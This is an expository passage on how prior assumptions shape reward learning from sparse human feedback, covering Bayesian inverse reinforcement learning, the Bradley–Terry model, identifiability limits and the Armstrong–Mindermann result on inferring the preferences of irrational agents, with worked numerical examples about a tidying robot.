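# Prior assumptions about human values in reward learning from little feedback

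## How a reward is inferred from feedback and what a prior adds

Reward learning is a set of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from their actions and choices. The result is a reward function, which scores each outcome or action by how good it is for the person concerned. A robot or a language model can then look for behaviour that scores well. Chatbot developers rely on reward learning because hardly anyone can define a helpful answer, though most people can recognise one, and roboticists rely on it for chores where the right result differs from one home to the next.

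Human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, and many reward functions fit a handful of answers equally well. A learner that settles on one of them after a few answers must also be relying on a prior, which is everything it assumes about the reward before it sees feedback from this person or on this task. A designer can write the prior down as probabilities or build it into the system's design or starting weights.

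A household robot that has to tidy its owner's living room faces the problem that "tidy" has no agreed meaning. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, describe people who keep their belongings in view because they forget whatever they can't see, and others who display the things they love and hide the rest. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four considerations behind such habits: whether a spot is practical, whether the person usually reaches for the thing there, whether related things end up together, and whether common sense would put it there. People weigh these differently and rarely write their rules down, so the robot has to work from feedback.

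That feedback could be a demonstration. The robot watches the owner tidy the room, then looks for a reward function that would explain what it saw. This is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Or the robot could show the owner pictures of two arrangements and ask which is better. Pairwise comparisons are now the standard way to train the models that score chatbot responses. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) give the usual reason: people can say which of two things is better more easily and reliably than they can give either an absolute score.

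### Three candidate rewards and one answer

To learn from a comparison, the robot needs an assumption about how the owner's answer depends on the owner's reward function. This is the choice model. The most common one takes its name from the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry, who published it in 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of two options, the Bradley–Terry model puts the probability that the person prefers A at

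$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If options A and B have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A's chance rises to 73% if its reward is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Only the difference in rewards enters the formula, so adding ten points to every outcome's reward leaves these probabilities the same and can't be detected from comparisons.

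Inferring a reward from demonstrations also requires a model of how the person chooses actions. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) makes the probability of each action proportional to $e^{\alpha Q}$. Here $Q$ is the total reward the person can expect if they take that action and then act as well as possible, and $\alpha$ represents how much the designer trusts the person to choose good actions.

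Bayes' rule turns the choice model round. It starts from the probability of the feedback given a reward function and yields the probability of a reward function given the feedback:

$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}$$

$P(R)$ is the prior probability of reward function $R$, and $P(D \mid R)$ comes from the choice model. The posterior, $P(R \mid D)$, is the learner's probability for $R$ after taking the feedback $D$ into account. The denominator only makes the posteriors add up to one.

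Suppose the robot considers just three reward functions for the living room. It shows the owner picture A, with a half-read novel on the arm of the sofa, and picture B, with the novel on the bookshelf. The owner picks A. The numbers below are invented. The last two columns give the posterior for two robots, one that began with equal probabilities and one that began with 10%, 70% and 20% because its designer expected most people to sort by category.

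| Candidate reward | A | B | Chance of picking A | Posterior, equal start | Posterior, 10/70/20 start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep things within reach | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 53% | 23% |
| Store like with like | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 16% | 50% |
| Keep the floor clear | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 30% | 27% |

If the candidates start with equal probabilities, the calculation for the top row is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27 + 0.50) = 0.53. The third candidate gives the same reward wherever the novel goes, as long as it is off the floor. It therefore assigns the owner's answer a probability of 0.50, and its own probability falls only slightly, from 0.33 to 0.30.

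Both robots got the same answer, but they now disagree about what the owner wants. The robot with equal starting probabilities would leave the novel on the sofa. The other still thinks the owner most likely wants books with books. After two more independent answers of the same strength, both would favor "keep things within reach", the first with 83% probability and the second with 64%. Until then, the designer's guess outweighs the owner's feedback in the second robot. That can help if the owner misread the pictures. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) lists as an advantage of priors that they keep a few data points from steering the learner away from the truth. The prior does this here only if the designer was right about this owner.

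The posterior from one round of feedback can serve as the prior for the next. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) does this, using demonstrations to form a rough first estimate of the reward and comparisons to refine it.

Daniel Dewey proposed a similar structure in work on long-term AI safety. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), he argued that designers should not give a very capable agent a single fixed goal. In the passage quoted in LessWrong's entry on value learning, the agent instead gets "a pool of possible utility functions", each with a probability that depends on what the agent has observed, and chooses actions by their expected value across the pool.

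### How many answers it takes

Real problems have far more than three candidates. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that typically infinitely many reward functions make the observed behaviour optimal. Ramachandran and Amir illustrate this with a world of four states. The expert keeps returning to one state, where the same action leads by chance to any of three states. A high reward at any one of those three would explain the behaviour, and an observer can't tell which it is by watching the expert.

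Information theory measures this shortfall in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. A comparison between two options can carry at most one bit, as *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out. Suppose the robot has 1,024 candidate rewards for the living room, all equally likely. Since 1,024 is $2^{10}$, the robot needs 10 more bits to identify the right one. If the owner never makes a mistake and every question splits the remaining candidates in half, ten answers are enough. Nine yes/no answers are too few, because they have only 512 possible patterns.

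Owners do make mistakes. If each answer is right with probability 80%, independently of the others, it carries at most

$$1 + 0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

Learning ten bits at 0.28 bits an answer takes about 36 answers. The robot needs more if it has to be confident of the result. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, studied the closely related task of finding an item's place in a sorted list when some comparisons come out wrong. They proved that the number of comparisons needed includes an extra term that grows as the tolerated risk of error shrinks. Their formula is exact only for very long lists, but for 1,024 places and a 1% risk of ending in the wrong one, it gives about 47 comparisons.

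Now give the robot a prior. It puts 90% on one candidate and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other 1,023. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, the average number of bits still missing, and here it is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 \;-\; 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{1023} \approx 1.47 \text{ bits}$$

The prior cuts the shortfall from 10 bits to about 1.5 before the owner answers anything. At 0.28 bits per answer, the robot then needs five or six answers on average, compared with 36 without the prior.

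When the owner's answers are always correct, the prior saves questions because the robot can start by asking whether the favourite is correct. Nine times in ten the answer is yes, and the robot can stop. Otherwise 1,023 candidates remain, and it needs about ten more questions. The average is two, which fits the general rule in *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) that the best strategy needs fewer questions on average than the prior's entropy plus one. An owner whose reward is not the favourite answers about eleven questions, one more than if the robot had started without a favourite.

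Five or six questions is the minimum, and any real series will need more. An answer gives the full 0.28 bits only when the question divides the probability evenly, which is impossible while a single candidate holds 90% of it. The first answer gives about 0.10 bits at best. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, measure a question's value as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's reward function. By this measure, the comparison of the two pictures of the novel, starting from equal probabilities, gives 0.99 − 0.79, or 0.20 bits, which is also less than it might have been. A badly chosen question gives almost no information. In their example, a robot asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which divides the range of speeds in half but which no person can answer.

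OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. That is acceptable for demonstrating a method, but few people would answer 900 questions about their living room.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, measured how much a better prior helps when questions are few. In their simulations, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee or a kitchen utensil past a person and various obstacles. A simulated teacher gives ten demonstrations but neglects one or two of the features that matter, such as the distance to the person. The baseline learner combines these demonstrations with a uniform prior over the feature weights and then asks for comparisons. Before asking for comparisons, the other learner keeps what the demonstrations suggest about the well-taught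 features, discards what they suggest about the neglected ones, and pushes the weights of apparently irrelevant objects towards zero. The arm movements it ranked highest scored 13.0% better than the baseline's on the true reward after five comparisons, and 11.3% better after ten.

Much of that gain came from discarding misleading information. A version that only suppressed the irrelevant objects beat the baseline but fell short of the full method, so part of the prior's advantage came from being less confident. The simulated people also chose exactly as the learner's choice model assumed, which makes any method of this kind look better than it is. A study with twelve real participants also found a clear benefit, but the experimenters told the system which features the demonstrations had neglected. The study therefore shows the value of a correct prior, but not how often a robot would have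 one.

### Where a prior can sit

In Bayes' rule the prior is a single term, $P(R)$. In a working system, assumptions about the reward enter in at least five places:

- The hypothesis space, which is the set of reward functions the learner is able to consider at all. Designers often make the reward a weighted sum of measured features, such as how far each object is from where the owner uses it. If no feature records whether an object is in view, no number of answers will teach the robot that its owner forgets whatever is in a drawer.
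- The probabilities over that space, like the 10/70/20 split in the table.
- The choice model. A robot that expected its owner to answer carelessly would have moved much less on the same answer about the novel.
- Structure learned from other tasks or other people. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use many users' comparisons to learn a reward basis, a small set of reward functions that all users share. For a new user the system learns only how to weight them. This takes few answers, and it also means that the system can't represent a taste that no mixture of the shared functions produces.
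- The weights of a pretrained model. In one version of *LoRe* the learner keeps every layer of an existing reward model fixed except the last, so what counts as a similar or a different response was settled before the first user arrived.

Designers usually state only the probabilities as a prior, and often not even those. *LoRe* looks for the reward functions that best fit the comparisons and states no prior over them. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues write that the Bayesian approach assumes the designer can express prior knowledge as a probability distribution. This is hard to do for the contents of a neural network's layers.

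A method can also contain a specific prior that its inventors never stated. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published an early IRL algorithm in 2000 that returns a single reward function and assigns no probabilities to the alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, when the expert's behaviour is optimal and fully known, this algorithm gives the same answer as picking the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior, which assumes that most situations carry almost no reward and a few carry a lot. Choi and Kim later showed that most of the earlier IRL algorithms can also be described as picking the most probable reward function under some prior, so people who used them were making assumptions about rewards, usually without having chosen them.

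The robot arm example involves several layers of assumptions. Merker and colleagues use "informed prior" to mean one distribution over feature weights. But someone also had to supply the list of candidate features, the choice model includes an assumption about which of them people attend to when they compare two movements, and a language model estimates which are irrelevant to the task. A statistical test on the demonstrations then flags features as neglected by the teacher. When the test wrongly flagged a feature the teacher had taught well, the robot discarded good information about it and did worse at first, until the comparisons made up the loss.

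## Priors written by hand: which features count and which rewards are likely

Bayesian IRL began with Ramachandran and Amir, and their method makes it easy to see where a designer's opinions about values come in. They treat the world as a set of states, such as all the possible arrangements of a living room, and attach a reward to each state. The learner records which action $a_i$ the person took in each state $s_i$. The probability of the whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of the single actions:

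$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_i \frac{e^{\alpha Q(s_i, a_i)}}{\sum_{a} e^{\alpha Q(s_i, a)}}$$

Multiplying them this way assumes that the person is trying to collect as much reward as possible, not experimenting, and acts by the same rule throughout. An owner who tidies differently before guests arrive violates the second assumption, unless the description of the state includes the guests.

### Four priors and what they imply about values

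Unless the designer knows better, Ramachandran and Amir give every state's reward the same distribution, independently of the others. They suggest four:

- Uniform between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, for a designer who claims to know only the range.
- Gaussian, with density proportional to $e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$, for problems where most states have negligible rewards.
- Laplace, with density proportional to $e^{-|r|/\sigma}$, for the same kind of problem.
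- Beta, with density proportional to $1/\sqrt{x(1-x)}$ where $x = r/R_{\max}$, for planning problems, where they expect low rewards almost everywhere and high rewards at a few goals.

Each choice of prior assumes something about how much people care about things. The table shows the predictions of three priors for a room with 1,000 states, all with a reward standard deviation of 1.

| Prior | States with a reward within 0.1 of zero | States with a reward beyond ±3 |
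|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 58 | 0 |
| Gaussian | 80 | 3 |
| Laplace | 132 | 14 |

A designer who picks the Laplace prior instead of the Gaussian expects the owner to care very little about more things and intensely about more things. The choice also affects how the learner divides reward among spots. Suppose a demonstration fits equally well whether one spot has a reward of 4 or four spots have a reward of 1 each. With $\sigma = 1$, the Gaussian prior makes the four-spot explanation about 400 ($e^6$) times as probable, because its penalty grows with the square of the reward. Under the Laplace prior, the two explanations are equally probable.

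The Beta density doesn't match the reason given for it, which is that there are only "a few goals". It is symmetric, so high rewards are as likely as low ones, and about a fifth of all states fall in the top tenth of the reward range. If a room had 1,000 places to put a novel, about 200 of them would be nearly perfect. A Beta distribution with more weight on low rewards could express "a few goals".

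Ramachandran and Amir also built a prior for problems like adventure games, where states that differ in one detail often have similar rewards. For example, whether a door is locked stops mattering once the player has the treasure. They encoded this similarity with an Ising prior, a formula from the physics of magnets that links the rewards of neighbouring states. On games they had generated, it recovered the rewards significantly better than a uniform or Gaussian prior. So knowledge of the domain can help a lot, at least when the designer knows how the rewards were made.

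### When the average reward contradicts the demonstrations

A posterior covers many reward functions, but the robot has to follow one plan. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the plan with the lowest expected loss is the best plan for the posterior mean, which is the average of the reward functions weighted by their probability.

Choi and Kim found a case where planning for the posterior mean contradicts the demonstrations. Five states stand in a row. One action moves the person right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always sends them to the left end. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the best policy is to keep trying to move right, as the demonstrations show. The learner already knows the middle rewards and has to infer the two at the ends, each between 0 and 1. Its priors are Gaussians centred on the true values,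 with a standard deviation of 1. Yet the best plan for the posterior mean is to stay at the left end once there. With a uniform prior, the plan also sends the person back to the left end from the neighbouring state.

Choi and Kim say this happens because the mean includes infinitely many reward functions that don't fit the behaviour. The priors are also less accurate than they look. The designer meant them to make the right end ten times as good as the left, but cutting such wide Gaussians off at 0 and 1 leaves them almost flat, with about equal averages of 0.47 for the left end and 0.54 for the right.

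Choi and Kim recommend using the single most probable reward function instead, which gives the correct policy in this example. Ramachandran and Amir had already objected that when a posterior has several peaks, the highest may represent the whole distribution badly. Ramachandran and Amir's proof still holds, but it concerns minimising expected loss under the posterior, so the result is only as good as the prior and the choice model.

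In larger simulated grids, Choi and Kim compared a uniform prior with the correct one, the Gaussian from which they had drawn the true rewards. With 36 unknown weights, the correct prior cut the error in the weights from 4.45 to 0.83. Part of this gap comes from the scale of the weights, since guessing zero for every weight would have given an error of only about 1.9. The learned policies performed almost equally well, falling short of the expert's by 0.16 with the correct prior and 0.13 with the uniform one. With 576 weights, the correct prior improved both the weights and the policy.

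A learner can therefore act well while being wrong about what a person values. In Choi and Kim's simulated car race, one driver gave reaching the goal a weight of 1 and speed a weight of 0.1, and didn't mind leaving the track. Their method estimated a weight of 0.29 for speed and −0.19 for leaving the track, a dislike the driver didn't have. The driver spent fewer than two of about twenty steps off the track, which looked much like avoiding leaving the track on purpose.

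### Rewards that no amount of data can tell apart

More demonstrations don't always settle such questions. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstrations. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) avoids this by choosing a reward that separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives as widely as possible. Some later algorithms had no stated rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), they returned an arbitrary one, and the optimisation routine broke the ties.

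The noisy choice model rules out the zero reward, under which people would act at random, but it leaves other ambiguities. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data, for demonstrations and for several kinds of comparison. This is called partial identifiability, meaning that the data can only narrow the reward down to a set.

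One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which changes a reward $R$ into

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero where the task ends. Suppose there is almost no discounting and $\Phi$ is 5 whenever the owner is holding the novel. The owner then gains 5 on picking it up and loses 5 on putting it down. The two cancel, so demonstrations can't show whether the owner has this extra reward.

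The other main ambiguity is whether a reward depends on a chance outcome or on the action that risks it. Suppose a vase placed on the edge of a shelf falls and breaks 10% of the time. One reward function gives −10 if the vase breaks, and another gives −1 for putting it on the edge, whether or not it breaks. Both average −1, so they predict the same behaviour. If carrying the vase to another room gives −2, the owner will leave it on the edge under either function.

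Bayes' rule can't separate the two rewards, because the demonstrations are equally probable under both:

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid D)}{P(R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}$$

The designer's initial odds never change. This is harmless while the robot stays in the same home, because both rewards lead to the same action. But suppose the robot moves to a home with a cat, where the vase falls half the time. The average penalty for having the vase on the edge is then 5 if the owner minds breakage, but still 1 if the owner minds the placement. The penalty for carrying the vase away is 2, so carrying it away is better under the first reward but worse under the second. The robot's choice therefore depends on the prior.

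Skalse and colleagues proved a much more general version. If an action's outcome probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, then for any number, some reward function that fits the data gives the action that average reward in the new environment. The proof depends on letting the reward vary with an action's outcome. Designers can remove this ambiguity by restricting the form of the reward, but the restriction is itself a prior. Ramachandran and Amir let rewards depend only on the state, because demonstrations usually contain little information about the value of actions. The reward can then represent an owner's preferences about how the room looks, but not about how the robot handled things, unless the state records it. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) think that nobody will realistically eliminate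 the ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### Why a uniform prior isn't neutral

A designer with no opinion might give all rewards equal probability. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, proved that this can favour some behaviours over others. Suppose a hallway has two doors, the left leading to a room with one shelf and the right to a room with two. Only the shelves carry rewards, all drawn from the same uniform distribution. The best shelf is in the right-hand room two times out of three, so before watching anyone, the learner gives 67% probability to a person turning right.

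Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer wants to be neutral about. Someone who knows nothing about the shelves has good reason to expect more traffic towards the room with two of them. Lazzati and Metelli want every policy to be equally probable, so they construct priors with that property. The priors differ between environments, and one that has the property in one environment may lack it in another. The two authors use these priors to choose a compromise and don't claim that people's rewards follow them.

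Lazzati and Metelli's compromise is to average the rewards that fit. If the expert always acts optimally, this average gives the expert's action a score of 1 and every other action a score of 0 in the states the expert visited. They tried it in a grid where the arrow actions moved the agent the opposite way from before. The resulting policy tried to repeat the expert's actions in the expert's squares, although "right" now meant moving left. With no preference between explanations, the learner has no basis for inferring where the expert was trying to go, so it copies the movements.

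### Which priors researchers use

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that designers can use the prior to add domain knowledge, and then assumes a uniform prior. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does the same. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the prior so broadly that almost any distribution over rewards would qualify.

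The most recent of these methods, from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026), puts a Gaussian prior on the rewards of small grids and a Gaussian process prior on those of larger problems. A Gaussian process usually encodes the belief that similar situations have similar rewards, and the designer chooses how to measure similarity. Gaussians are practical here because a formula gives the distance between posterior and prior, which the method needs at every step of training. On larger problems the designer also sets how heavily the prior counts relative to the demonstrations, a weight that Bayes' rule would otherwise fix.

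Across 100 random grids, the method's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90.1% of states, so they were very well calibrated. But the true rewards were Gaussian, like the prior, so this tests the calculation and not whether a Gaussian prior suits human values. The method also played Lunar Lander and two Atari games well, and the rewards in those games were not drawn from a Gaussian. However, those tests measured how well the method played, and it could play well even if it had learned the wrong reward.

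The grids also show how much depends on the prior when there are few demonstrations. Five demonstrations of five steps each cover at most 25 of the 64 squares. When Bajgar and colleagues used the posterior to score the truly best policy, it got 64 points on average, against 112 for the policy planned from the posterior mean. The truly best policy crosses squares that the demonstrations gave little information about, where the posterior still allowed for negative rewards.

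All these papers are mainly about computing a posterior, and a convenient prior is good enough for that. But someone who wants to know what a particular person values needs a reason to believe the prior. Most of these papers give less justification for theirs than Ramachandran and Amir did in their short list of reasons in 2007.

### A feature left off the list

The distributions matter less than the list of things the reward can depend on. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the familiar weighted sum of known features:

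$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots$$

Each $\phi$ is a feature and each $w$ is its weight. Leaving a feature out amounts to being certain that its weight is zero, which gives every other weight a prior probability of zero. Evidence can raise a prior probability of 1% but not one of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence. A Gaussian process allows more complicated combinations of features, but only of the features it is given.

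Suppose an owner wants things in view and doesn't care whether they are near the sofa. Anything in view has a reward of 2 and anything hidden has a reward of 0. One robot's list of features contains only nearness. It considers two candidate rewards, "near is worth 2" and "no preference", and starts by giving them equal probability. A second robot's list contains both features, and it also considers the candidate "in view is worth 2".

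Each robot asks ten times whether something should go on the coffee table, which is near and in view, or in a cupboard across the room, which is far and out of view. The owner picks the table nine times, about as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Then each robot asks ten times about a closed drawer beside the sofa and an open shelf across the room. The owner picks the shelf nine times.

| Robot's list | After ten answers | After twenty answers |
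|---|---|---|
| Near | Near 97.5%, no preference 2.5% | No preference 99.98% |
| Near, in view | Near 49.4%, in view 49.4%, no preference 1.3% | In view 99.9% |

After ten answers, the one-feature robot gives an 87% chance that the owner would choose the drawer over the shelf, when the real chance is 12%. After ten more, it is even more confident in a different false conclusion, that the owner doesn't care. The two-feature robot, given the same first ten answers, remains uncertain whether they reflect nearness or visibility.

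Choosing questions carefully doesn't help the one-feature robot. Both pairs of pictures contrast a near place with a far one, so the robot calculates that they are equally informative and has no reason to ask about the drawer. A formal guarantee can fail in the same way. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) choose demonstrations so that the final policy is nearly optimal with high probability under the posterior. In their illustration, the learner knows that only the rewards of mud, water and lava are unknown. The one-feature robot could get such a guarantee for storing everything near the sofa, because no other policy does better under either of its candidates.

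In 2020, Andreea Bobu and colleagues published a way to notice these gaps, which they called hypothesis space misspecification. Their robot estimates the weights together with how closely the person seems to follow any reward it can express. If even the best weights explain a correction badly, the robot learns less from it. In the example, this would help after twenty answers, when the owner's choices look random to the one-feature robot, but not after ten, because nearness explains those answers well. A careless owner's choices would also look random, so the check can't distinguish a missing feature from carelessness.

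In their robot arm study, Merker, Walker and Bobu continue this work by testing for neglected features. The test examines only the features on the list, so somebody still has to think of including visibility.

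## Why simplicity alone cannot separate values from mistakes

All the calculations so far have used a choice model in which people usually pick the option with the higher reward. Economists who estimate preferences assume much the same. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and describe their shared assumption that people maximise expected reward and that random shocks account for the variation in what they do. Random shocks don't account for mistakes that people repeat, such as giving in to temptation or underestimating how long a job will take. A learner that allows only for random error will treat a repeated mistake as a preference.

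A more ambitious learner could try to infer both what a person wants and how their choices fall short of it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that no learner can separate the two from behaviour alone. They also argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, although it solves many similar ones.

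### Any reward fits any behaviour

Suppose someone accepts cake whenever a host offers it. Perhaps they like cake and act rationally. Perhaps they dislike cake and are perfectly anti-rational, so they always do what is worst for them. Perhaps they take it out of habit and want nothing at all. A helpful robot should bring more cake in the first case and hide it in the second, while in the third, nothing the robot does matters to the person.

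Armstrong and Mindermann split each explanation into two parts, a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. It contains all of the person's rationality, biases and habits. A planner–reward pair is compatible with a person whose policy is $\pi$ if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The learner in this setup already has the whole policy, so it can predict the cake eater perfectly and gains no information from watching for longer. It only has to infer how much of the policy comes from the reward and how much from the planner.

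Their first theorem is that, for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into $\pi$. The proof uses a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward, so no behaviour can rule out any reward function.

Counting the possibilities in a small case gives the same result. Suppose a person can either take a cake or leave it, and there are three possible rewards: liking cake, disliking it and not caring. A planner assigns one of the two actions to each reward, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners and 24 planner–reward pairs. If the person takes the cake, 12 pairs are consistent with that choice, four for each reward. If all 24 pairs were equally probable beforehand, each reward has a probability of one third both before and after the choice.

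To apply Bayes' rule, the learner needs the probability of the policy given each reward:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

This cannot be calculated without $P(p)$, a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann see the result as an instance of David Hume's argument that we cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further assumption.

Watching the person somewhere new doesn't help either, because the learner here already knows what the person would do anywhere. The earlier robot, which couldn't tell whether its owner minded a broken vase or a badly placed one, could find out by watching the owner in a home with a cat, if it knew that the owner chose well. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves a related result about people who learn from experience. Someone who misperceives how good each outcome was can behave exactly like an accurate person in a world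 where the outcomes really were that good, so an observer who sees only their actions can't tell the two apart.

### How costly a wrong guess can be

The standard measure of the damage is regret, the reward a person loses because the robot didn't follow the best policy for them. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1 and the robot either serves cake or doesn't. If cake is worth 1 to the person and no cake is worth −1, a robot that serves none has a regret of 2, the largest possible. If the rewards are reversed, a robot that serves cake has the same regret. A robot that decides by tossing a coin gets an average reward of 0 in both cases, so its regret is 1.

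That is the best guarantee available. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for every policy a robot might follow, some reward function gives it at least half the worst possible regret:

$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

The robot's regret under $R$ and its regret under $-R$ add up to the difference in reward between the best and worst policies under $R$, because the reward the robot earns is added in one and subtracted in the other, so it cancels. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be half of that difference or more.

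This is a worst case, in which an opponent picks the person's reward after seeing the robot's plan. A robot that knew most people like cake would do much better on average. But that knowledge is a prior, and the theorem shows that the robot couldn't have learned it by watching people eat cake unless it assumed something about how they choose.

### Three simple explanations of anyone

Problems like this usually go away if the learner prefers simple explanations. "The sun rises every day" and "the sun rises every day until next Tuesday" fit the past equally well, but hardly anyone takes the second seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of something. A million nines have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million digits from a ten-sided die almost certainly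 have high complexity because no program that prints them is much shorter than a list of the digits. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit in its program.

Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three planner–reward pairs that fit any person at all. They call these pairs degenerate.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the cake eater |
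|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the person's policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Acts by habit and wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Rational and likes taking cake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Anti-rational and dislikes taking cake |

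The greedy pair may sound fine for cake, but it also implies that someone who trips on the stairs wanted to trip.

All three pairs take little code to build. The shortest program that prints any compatible pair can be extended to apply the planner to the reward, which gives the person's policy. A few more lines can then package that policy as an indifferent planner with a reward of zero, or define a reward of 1 for any action that matches the policy and attach a search for the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair needs two more minus signs. The extra code is the same for every person, however complicated, so each degenerate pair is at most a constant number of bits longer than the simplest compatible pair.

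We can also add two minus signs to the true pair $(p, R)$ to get $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ is a planner that treats every reward as its opposite. The new pair predicts exactly the same behaviour and is about as complex, but under $-R$ everything the person values counts as bad.

The three accounts of the cake eater make identical predictions, which would be harmless in most sciences. Two theories that predict the same eclipses, for example, are equally good for predicting eclipses. But according to *preferences as an instinctive stance*, the purpose of attributing preferences to people is to satisfy them, and the three accounts call for different kinds of help.

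### How much of this is proved

The result about degenerate pairs holds for "reasonable" programming languages. Switching languages changes a pair's complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. For example, someone could design a language in which the one-character program "0" prints the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language $c$-reasonable if the rewriting steps add at most $c$ bits. The theorem follows almost immediately from this definition. The substantive claim is that $c$ is small in ordinary languages, which is plausible because the steps need little more than a loop, a comparison and some minus signs.

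The extra lines add a constant number of bits, and the size of that constant matters a great deal. If it were 200 bits, a degenerate pair could be $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$, times less probable than the simplest pair, and a learner using the simplicity prior would ignore it. In the NIPS reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), a referee objected that the constant could be large and asked for an upper limit, which the published paper doesn't give.

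Simplicity misleads the learner only if the degenerate pairs are simpler than the true pair, not just nearly the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that they are simpler, and give three arguments.

One argument is that human irrationality is intricate. In an experiment cited as evidence, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A true planner would have to get such details right for every bias. But the person's policy contains those details too, and every compatible pair of planner and reward has to reproduce the policy. The argument therefore shows that the true pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the other compatible pairs.

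Their better argument is that deciding what counts as a mistake takes information that isn't in the behaviour. Someone has to judge that paying more for chocolate because of a social security number is a bias, while paying more because it tastes good is not. People make such judgments differently. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. But if reasonable people disagree, many pairs are acceptable, and the conjecture has to hold even for the simplest of them.

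The remaining argument is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for separating values from mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as evidence but not proof.

The true pair may still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour. If people pursue goals with imperfect mental machinery, the goals and the machinery together might be the most compact description of what they do. Every degenerate pair would then contain that description plus a few extra lines, so simplicity would favour the true pair. The referee who complained about the constant also called the complexity assumption strong and unjustified, but found the authors' reply convincing and raised the paper's score. The conjecture seems more likely than not, but it is much less secure than the theorem that any reward fits any behaviour. Even if the conjecture is false,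 the true pair's mirror image, with every value reversed, is within $c$ bits of the true pair in complexity, and the proof doesn't determine which of the two is shorter.

### Attempts to get around the result

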